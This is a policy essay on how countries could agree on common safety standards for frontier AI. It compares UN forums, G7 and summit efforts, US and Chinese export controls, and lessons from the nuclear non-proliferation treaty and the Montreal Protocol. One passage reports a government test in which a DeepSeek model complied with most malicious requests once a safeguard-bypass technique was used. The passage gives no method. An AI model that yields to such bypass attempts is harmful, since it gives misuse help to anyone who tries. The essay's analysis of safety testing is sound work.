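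If all countries must follow the same policy, they can't test alternatives, which is a serious drawback when nobody knows which policy works. If each of five possible approaches had an independent 30% chance of success, five countries trying one each would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 30% if all five adopted the same approach. A common minimum standard preserves most of this advantage if it specifies the required result and lets each country choose how to achieve it. One country could then license developers, another could make them buy insurance, and a third could put inspectors inside laboratories, provided that models in all three passed the same test.

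A minimum standard rules out experimenting with no safeguards. When the American judge Louis Brandeis defended letting states try new policies in 1932, he assumed they could do so "without risk to the rest of the country". A country can meet that condition with lax rules on office software, but not with lax rules on AI models that can help make a pathogen, because other countries would share the harm if the experiment failed.

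Calling the standard a minimum does little to reduce delay. The UN decided in 2019 to negotiate a cybercrime convention and adopted it in December 2024, when it still needed 40 ratifications to take effect. A frontier model can be obsolete within a year. Narrow agreements between a few governments can be much faster. The United States and China agreed on the incident channel within a week of the formal proposal, though only after months of talks and without settling the hard details.

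Countries can pass their own laws while they negotiate, which limits the harm from delay. But a government could use the talks as a reason to wait. Negotiators could guard against this by having members apply the draft provisionally, or by starting with incident reporting and adding test limits later.

A minimum standard addresses poor local fit better than it addresses the other drawbacks of common rules, because countries can add to it. If the common test covers dangerous requests in English and Mandarin, Kenya can add tests in Kiswahili, where AI judges in the joint exercises were less reliable, without any other country's agreement. It is harder to resolve a clash between the minimum itself and local institutions, which MIRI's research ban might cause in the United States. A workable minimum should avoid such duties even if they would improve safety.

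### The forums that want to write the rules

Someone still has to set the minimum standard, and several forums want that role. According to a count cited by the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it works | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
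| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 member states, with companies and civil society | Open discussion, which two co-chairs summarise | An 18-page summary |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Experts assess evidence and make no rules | Briefs, including one on risks from AI agents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join, with China as initiator and host | Talks between governments | A stated aim of shared rules and standards |
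| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU, plus guests | Leaders agree by consensus | Voluntary codes and commitments |
| AI summits | Countries and companies the host invites | The host leads the drafting, and each country decides whether to sign | Declarations and company pledges |

#### The United Nations

The UN bodies grew out of an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 and a digital compact that all 193 member states adopted a year later, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The Dialogue meets every year to discuss safety, the needs of countries with little AI capacity, and how national rules can work together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

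The UN's forum on AI governance held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds that the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Protecting children stood out as a theme in the co-chairs' summary. No government opposes that aim, and it does not require any country to give up its lead in frontier AI. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities, which would still fall far short of a test with a pass mark.

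The Scientific Panel may be more useful for a common standard because it has no power to make one. Governments that would never accept a UN rule can still use a shared account of an incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which the panel covered in its brief on AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wants to add a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

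#### Shanghai and the G7

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. China has since founded the organization in Shanghai. The proposal was to coordinate rules and technical standards while fully respecting differences in national policy. This approach will attract governments that fear foreign interference, but it also makes precise rules difficult, because a standard that accommodates every difference in policy cannot require any country to change its own.

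China's diplomats have made this offer while criticizing Western groups. ABC News reports that the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" and recommended open-source models, China's main AI export. Each superpower thus presents its own technology as the way for other countries to stay independent.

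The G7 should find it easier to agree on precise rules because it has few members and their political systems are broadly similar. Yet its 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI was voluntary and general. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the leaders' commitments at their June 2026 summit in Evian included child safety and a move from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, but China was absent. Even an excellent G7 standard would therefore not cover one of the two countries where it matters most.

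#### The summit series

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm. The next host, South Korea, obtained written safety commitments from companies. France then moved the focus to action and investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement.

India made the New Delhi summit of February 2026 much more open to the public. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that at least 20 heads of state and government came, but that attendees noticed fewer of the senior officials and executives who make policy. More than 80 countries signed the final declaration, including the United States. Kratsios had rejected global governance days earlier, but the United States could sign without contradicting him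 because the text contained no binding commitments.

#### Broad consent or precise rules

Consensus among many governments is difficult even when nearly all of them are willing. Suppose each government has an independent 98% chance of accepting a particular clause. Seven governments would all accept it 87% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only 2% of the time. Negotiators usually respond by making the clause vaguer until nobody objects. Voting avoids that problem, but the General Assembly cannot bind states to such a rule by vote, and its 117–2 vote on the Scientific Panel did not change American policy.

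A small membership isn't enough to produce precise standards, as the G7's vague code shows. The Basel Committee has members from 28 jurisdictions, yet it writes banking standards down to exact percentages. Its members are specialists with a permanent mandate who return to the same text year after year, while summit leaders have a few days to finish a communiqué.

Specialists from a limited group of countries, including the United States and China, could realistically draft the tests, while a much broader forum debates and adopts the principles. The G20 could help connect the two groups because its members include both superpowers and India, Brazil and South Africa. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband has said he wants to use it to seek a single set of global standards.

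The drawback of this route is that countries outside the drafting group receive a finished text they did not help write. Founders could reduce this problem by publishing drafts, answering objections in writing and giving later members a full vote on revisions. Letting any member's laboratory propose a harder or better test would also help, since a test's authority depends more on whether it works than on who proposed it.

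### Whether companies are writing rules for themselves

AI company executives, as well as governments, are trying to shape the rules. At the Evian summit, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Three months later, Altman asked the Security Council for common standards on measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei told the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

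Companies have a commercial reason to want one rulebook, because complying with a single standard is cheaper than complying with 30. A demanding standard can also hurt smaller competitors. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's plan for slower development, Karpf (2026) argues that the plan serves Anthropic's interests. Karpf, who studies politics and the media at George Washington University, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial pressure weakens good intentions. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, warned about the race. He describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because the government would require rivals to adopt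 practices that Anthropic already had.

Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators who would work inside each company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the state requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would sooner or later apply for one. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts for a client that paid it very well.

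Karpf is right about incentives but less convincing when he suggests that Amodei simply wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The advantage to Anthropic has also shrunk since Karpf wrote, because OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November. And a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer, just as a braking standard helps pedestrians as well as the carmaker that already has good brakes.

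Motives are therefore a poor guide to a rule's quality. Better guides are who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether the proposer would ever fail its own test. The American agency that supervises national banks offers a workable model. It charges the banks fees, but its examiners are public employees, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot hire another. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way and bar evaluators from working for a company for, say, two years after examining it. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small developers most of the cost.

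Other critics would accept the companies' offer but change its terms. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) sets two conditions. Governments and civil society must help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and the standards must be enforceable. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says donations did not influence the article.

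The article cites money laundering and banking rules as proof that international standards can be enforced. It says the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers from a different group of countries founded it in 1974. More importantly, Basel's record supports the argument less than the article suggests, because the EU kept its exemption for derivatives after the committee lowered the EU's rating over it.

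Brookings would also extend the standards to market conduct, including access to computing power and openness to outside software developers. Those rules might greatly limit the companies' power. But it would be a mistake to put them in the same agreement as limits on dangerous abilities, because China and the United States have some common interest in preventing an engineered pandemic and very little in opening their AI markets to each other's companies. Competition authorities can act against market power under national law without a treaty.

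Neither of the Brookings conditions requires a seat for any country outside the G7. A body could include G7 ministries and campaign groups, enforce its rules strictly, and still give Nigeria or Indonesia a standard written by American companies and their home governments. Companies know the most about how their models behave, so they should be required to supply evidence and allowed to comment on drafts. Governments should hold the votes, including those of countries that only use the models.

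## Equal rules for unequal countries

A vote would give these countries a say, but the rules could still be unfair to them. A government that calls an AI standard unfair may mean that it binds some countries and spares others, or that identical rules cost a poor country far more, relative to its means, than a rich one. Fixing the first problem can worsen the second, because extending a rule to every country can add to poor countries' costs.

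### The nuclear treaty's two classes of state

The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty gives its members permanently different rights. Its text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China met that deadline, and no other country can gain the same status, however responsibly it behaves.

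All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor all their peaceful nuclear material. The five promise not to hand weapons over or help others get them, but the treaty does not require them to accept inspections. Each of them can also veto any amendment, including one that would end its own privileges.

In return, the treaty allows the second group to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires members that can help to share equipment and knowledge, with particular regard to developing areas. It also requires all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The disarmament promise is a norm because it sets no deadline or number of warheads and provides for no inspections. The second group's duty to accept inspections is much closer to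 a standard.

The five have partly kept the first promise. The agency helps many poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, but suppliers restrict sales of uranium enrichment equipment because it can also make material for bombs.

Progress on nuclear disarmament was substantial and then stalled. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

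The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. A government deciding whether to tell inspectors where its data centres are could take this as a warning that sites open to inspection may still be attacked.

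The treaty has probably still made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the number today is nine. But the unequal terms gave some countries a reason to stay out. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and has never joined. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

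An AI treaty would repeat the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 deadline if it let companies keep any model they had trained before a certain date and stopped everyone else from training one as capable. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training runs would have some of this effect, because the leading companies would keep the models they already have. A testing standard for frontier models would instead apply mainly to the countries with the technology, which would accept inspections, because most other countries would have little to inspect.

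### American limits on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In AI, these controls are the main evidence for the first complaint because they apply to countries by name.

The newest rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule will bring much more scrutiny to sales to third-party data centres abroad.

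"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Those chips would need roughly 38 days for a training run of 10^24 calculations and more than ten years for one of 10^26, the threshold for California's safety law. The chip rule therefore restricts Chinese companies at far less computing power than the level at which California requires a safety framework from its own developers.

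The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, so one of them can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. Neither company has to show that anyone has tested the models that run in its data centre.

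Chinese officials have objected to such controls for years. When the Biden administration proposed a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said the system would severely damage companies everywhere, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn most of it. The ministry was still protesting in October 2026, as the headline of Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) shows.

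The more serious objection is that talk of safety disguises an attempt to hold China back. In a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write of strategic measures taken "under the guise of 'technology control'". They argue that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and that they make countries less willing to cooperate on risks that threaten everyone.

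#### The security defence

Defenders reply that limits on a rival are security measures, which nobody expects to apply equally. A country that refuses to sell missiles to an enemy doesn't claim to be setting a standard for missile safety.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China's government could use advanced AI for repression, cyberattacks and war, and that chips are the resource its developers lack most. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would gain commercially from these controls because it competes with the companies they would restrict.

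It also argues that a larger American lead should leave more time for caution, because close competition pressures companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. In the first game, China could then no longer take the lead by relaxing its rules and would gain less from doing so. The study of unequal racers by Roussel and colleagues suggests another possibility, in which the leader pauses and the weaker country races to catch up.

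Anthropic presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. The US government's testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are worrying, but they support a common testing standard at least as well as they support chip controls. A standard would require the missing tests, while the chip rule would treat DeepSeek the same way even if its next model refused every malicious request.

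A restriction may be part of a safety standard if the restricted country could end it by passing a test, but it is a security measure if the country would have to stop being a rival. The chip controls are security measures. They may be justified, but only as security policy.

A penalty changes B's choice only if B can avoid it by complying. Suppose that in the first game A lowers B's payoff by 3 whatever B does. If A is strict, B now gets 2 from strict rules and 4 from lax ones, instead of 5 and 7. Lax rules are still better for B by 2.

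Chip controls would be an unfair way to enforce AI certification against China, because another country that failed could fix its regulator and receive chips again, while China would stay cut off even if it passed the same audit. Washington could solve this by agreeing in advance which chips a certified China could buy. But there is little sign of such an offer. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while talking to Beijing, and Bessent left them out of his September proposal.

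### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters already have to register certain transfers.

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, which a Chinese magazine article, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists:

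- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

It would also ban exports of some technologies, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The restrictions mainly cover selling or licensing the underlying technology, foreign takeovers of its owner, and installing unpublished models abroad.

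荣 connects the draft with Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus is a real case of an AI company moving abroad, but nothing indicates that it left to avoid safety tests.

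The commerce ministry said one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. The list partly supports this, since it would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious software. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. Analysts in a state-run newspaper were more open about the commercial side, saying the changes would stop core technologies from leaving China (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

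Two features show that the rules for large models are mostly about keeping an advantage. First, a model can drop out of the world's top ten because competitors overtake it, without becoming any safer. Second, technology a company has already published is exempt. 荣 notes that Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would come under the controls, while the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would not, although all three have more than 2 trillion parameters. A rule aimed at safety would focus more on the published models, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

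China's draft therefore weakens its complaint about American controls, though the American controls are more severe. They deny Chinese companies equipment they need, while the Chinese rules mostly leave foreign customers free to use Chinese models. Neither country has submitted its list to a shared test, and companies in Indonesia or Brazil have to comply with both.

### What compliance costs a poor country

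The second complaint would remain even if every rule applied to everyone, because few governments have the specialists, laboratory and computing power needed to check a frontier model.

Specialists are the hardest resource for a regulator to find. The EU's AI Office, one of the richest regulators in the world, needs an estimated 160 people to supervise models. Those people could earn several times as much at the companies they would supervise, and a ministry in Freetown or Dhaka would have to compete for them.

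Laboratories are also scarce. Governments founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members. Kenya was the only member from Africa.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, but testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them could just about load it. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $750,000, which is a lot for a small ministry but far less than the price of a training run.

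Suppose a national laboratory employs 40 specialists at $150,000 each, runs four large trials at $2 million each and spends $1 million on hardware every year. It costs $15 million a year. That is 0.0005% of national income in a country with a $3 trillion economy, but 0.075% in one with a $20 billion economy, a share 150 times as large. If the poorer country's government collects 15% of national income in revenue, the laboratory takes 0.5% of that revenue, which could otherwise fund clinics and schools.

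If 190 countries each ran the same four trials on the same four models, they would spend $2.85 billion a year, and most of that money would be wasted because two or three good laboratories could tell them almost as much. A common standard should therefore require that somebody competent tests each model and that every government can see the results, without requiring every country to own a laboratory.

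Poorer countries would still need some staff to read the results, report incidents and represent them when members revise the tests. They couldn't make much use of their votes without someone who understands safety cases.

### What developing countries have asked for

Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI and less often for exemptions from safety rules. The agenda in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reflects this. It includes help with high-performance computing and related skills, access to AI applications, and the development of open-source software, open data and open models.

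Before the Geneva session in July, one of the co-chairs, Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. The other, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that some countries are still struggling with basic connectivity (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). A pathogen designed with a model's help would reach people in those countries too, and their hospitals would probably cope worse, though their governments may see testing models for this ability as a rich country's priority.

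At the Paris summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective work on AI governance and standards, but said governance must also ensure access for the global South, which is short of computing power, talent, data and money. India's own 2025 AI guidelines rely mainly on existing laws. India has enough engineers and ambition to build a frontier model one day, so it has reason to resist any agreement that reserves such models for today's leading countries.

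The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024 focused on development, skills and infrastructure. At a summit in Kigali the next year, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Sierra Leone's and Algeria's statements to the Security Council showed that some African governments want more than money from an AI agreement.

Many countries also want to help write the common AI standards. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance efforts outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The new organization in Shanghai has attracted 29 founding members, including Indonesia and Pakistan, partly by addressing complaints about this exclusion (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

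#### Rules that arrive after the leaders

The economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries had protected their own young industries and later told poor countries not to. Critics of AI standards similarly charge that American companies built their first powerful models with almost no AI-specific regulation, and that some of them want demanding rules for everyone now that they lead.

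Anthropic's position partly supports the critics' argument. The company wants democracies to secure a large lead in AI and then use it to shape the world's rules, because it expects this to produce better terms. It worries about authoritarian government and has stated no objection to an Indian frontier model, but India would still receive rules written by countries that were already ahead.

The timing also has an innocent explanation. Governments had little reason to require pathogen-risk tests for AI models in 2019, when no model could give useful help with a pathogen. Drug companies also existed before drug regulation, and it would be odd to exempt a new manufacturer because older ones had once sold untested medicines.

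The charge is much stronger when the leaders exempt what they have already built. The EU gave providers of models already on the market two extra years to comply. A short transition is reasonable, but a permanent exemption would repeat the nuclear treaty's 1967 cutoff. A fair agreement would require the leading companies' existing models, including those used only internally, to pass the same tests before it required anything of a new entrant.

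### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that countries can share a goal but have different duties. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best-known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam.

#### Later deadlines

The original agreement let a developing country meet each limit ten years late, as long as it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. A country of 50 million people could keep the delay if it used less than 15,000 tonnes a year, but would face the earlier deadlines if it used more, even if it was no richer.

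Members of the Montreal Protocol later agreed that all countries would meet the same goal of ending CFC production and consumption, with a deadline of 2000 for richer countries and 2010 for developing countries. They then moved the richer countries' deadline up to 1996, with small exceptions, which widened the gap to 14 years.

#### A fund

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they didn't want to pay for a problem that richer countries had largely caused. They joined after members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of compliance. If a factory in India would have spent $5 million on equipment that used CFCs and an ozone-safe version cost $7 million, the fund could cover the $2 million difference.

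Richer members pay according to the UN's scale for sharing costs, and they have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991. The committee that spends the money has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If it can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore impose conditions or approve spending without support from the other group.

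#### Trade limits

From 1990, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the agreement. Bans on exports and on some products containing them followed. Members could exempt a non-member if they found that it was complying anyway. A company in a non-member country lost customers only while its country refused to follow the rules, and companies gained little by moving production to such a country.

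The members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible because customs officers could not identify such goods. Trager and colleagues' proposal to ban goods developed with the help of AI from an uncertified country would face the same difficulty.

#### Results

The UN's ozone agreements have 198 parties, including every UN member. The world has phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. In early 2023 a scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

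In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and a year later another team traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The scientists had found the violation by measuring the air in other countries, so they didn't need China's permission.

#### What transfers to AI

The ozone fund is the easiest part to copy. An AI version could pay for incident offices, training and shares in a regional laboratory, and give poorer members half the votes on spending. The UN secretary-general has already reported on ways to finance AI capacity, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note, but those options are voluntary. The ozone fund's assessed contributions gave poorer countries funding they could plan around.

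An AI fund could also replace what a safety rule takes away, as the ozone fund did when it helped countries keep their refrigerators without the harmful chemicals. If a limit on AI help with biology blocked the model that rural clinics depend on, the fund could pay for a version with stronger safeguards that still gave medical advice. To avoid the vagueness of the nuclear treaty's promise to share technology, the agreement itself should probably state the amount of support and the deadline for providing it.

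The later deadlines are much harder to copy for AI. Ozone damage depends on the world's total emissions, so if countries with 15% of emissions start late, the others can still achieve most of the reduction. With AI, a single engineered pandemic could cause most of the possible harm, whether the model behind it came from a rich or a poor country. Some countries can be given more time to open a national AI office, but a ban on releasing models that have failed a test of dangerous abilities has to apply to every country from the start.

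Two other conditions that helped the ozone agreement are missing for AI. Companies had found workable substitutes for most uses of CFCs, but nobody has a substitute for advanced AI models that is equally capable and guaranteed to be safe. Foreign scientists could also detect CFC emissions by measuring the air, but they can't detect a secret training run this way.

### Duties that follow what a country builds or hosts

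Equal application means the same standard, the same method of judging and the same consequences for every country. It allows differentiated obligations, which vary with a country's means or responsibility, if every country faces the same rule about when a duty begins and no country can use its poverty or power to release a model that others would have to withhold. Paying for a poor country's laboratory meets both conditions, as does a duty to license frontier training that applies once a country has such training. A lower pass mark for poor countries would violate the second condition, and an exemption for today's leaders would violate both.

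Many supporters of common rules would base a country's duties on what it builds or hosts rather than its wealth. Kenya and Malaysia are a good test of this approach because Kenya has no frontier developer, while Malaysia has large data centres that mainly serve foreign companies.

If a country's duties depended on its wealth, Kenya and Malaysia might both qualify for a delay in applying the standard. A delay would do little harm in Kenya, where nobody is about to train a frontier model. But a developer that wanted to avoid inspections could rent 32,000 H100s in Malaysia and complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 90 days. Malaysia would earn the rental income while every country shared the risk, and the delay would have created the kind of refuge that a common standard is supposed to prevent.

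If duties follow activity, the division could look like this:

| | Kenya | Malaysia | United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and answer other governments' alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outlaw the removal of safeguards to make weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declare large data centres and admit inspectors | Only if it hosts one | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the developer of a large run has a licence | Only if it hosts one | Yes | Yes |
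| License developers and have their models tested | Only if it gains a developer | Only if it gains a developer | Yes |
| See test results and vote on the standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Malaysia would have to check whether a foreign company's home regulator had licensed the run, and stop it if not. It wouldn't have to judge whether the company's model could help make a pathogen. The checks would take engineers and inspectors, but a charge on hosting could help pay for them. The 32,000 chips would be worth about $960 million at $30,000 each, and an annual charge of 0.5% of their value would raise $4.8 million, enough for 48 inspectors at $100,000 each. If neighbouring countries had the same duty, the developer couldn't avoid the charge by moving to Indonesia.

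A developer might instead divide a run among ten countries so that each part stayed below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the American chip rule counts "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network, as one. A common standard could address this problem by adopting that definition without the part that depends on where a customer has its headquarters.

Somebody in Nairobi could download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with a few rented chips, too few to reach any threshold based on computing power. Every country therefore needs the first two duties in the table, and some poor countries would need help to carry them out. The best protection against such misuse is still the test that the model's developer should have passed before publishing it.

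Each country's financial contribution should depend on its wealth, as in the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund, even though its duties depend on its AI activity. Norway, for example, has no frontier developer and would have few duties, but it can easily afford to contribute to Kenya's AI office. The companies that train the largest models should perhaps pay an additional charge.

Negotiators can also write a neutrally worded rule with a particular country in mind. A strict limit on publishing weights would affect China more at present, while a limit on total computing power would affect the United States more. Each government will favour the threshold that its rival finds harder to meet. A government that proposes a threshold should have to show what danger it addresses and accept it for its own developers too.

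India would be the hardest case if it trained its first frontier model in, say, 2029. It would take on every duty of a developer's home country at once, without the unregulated years that American companies had. The fund could pay for part of its laboratory and lend it experienced examiners, so that a shortage of them didn't hold up a safe model. But India's model should have to pass the same test as an American or Chinese one, because other countries would face the same danger if it failed.
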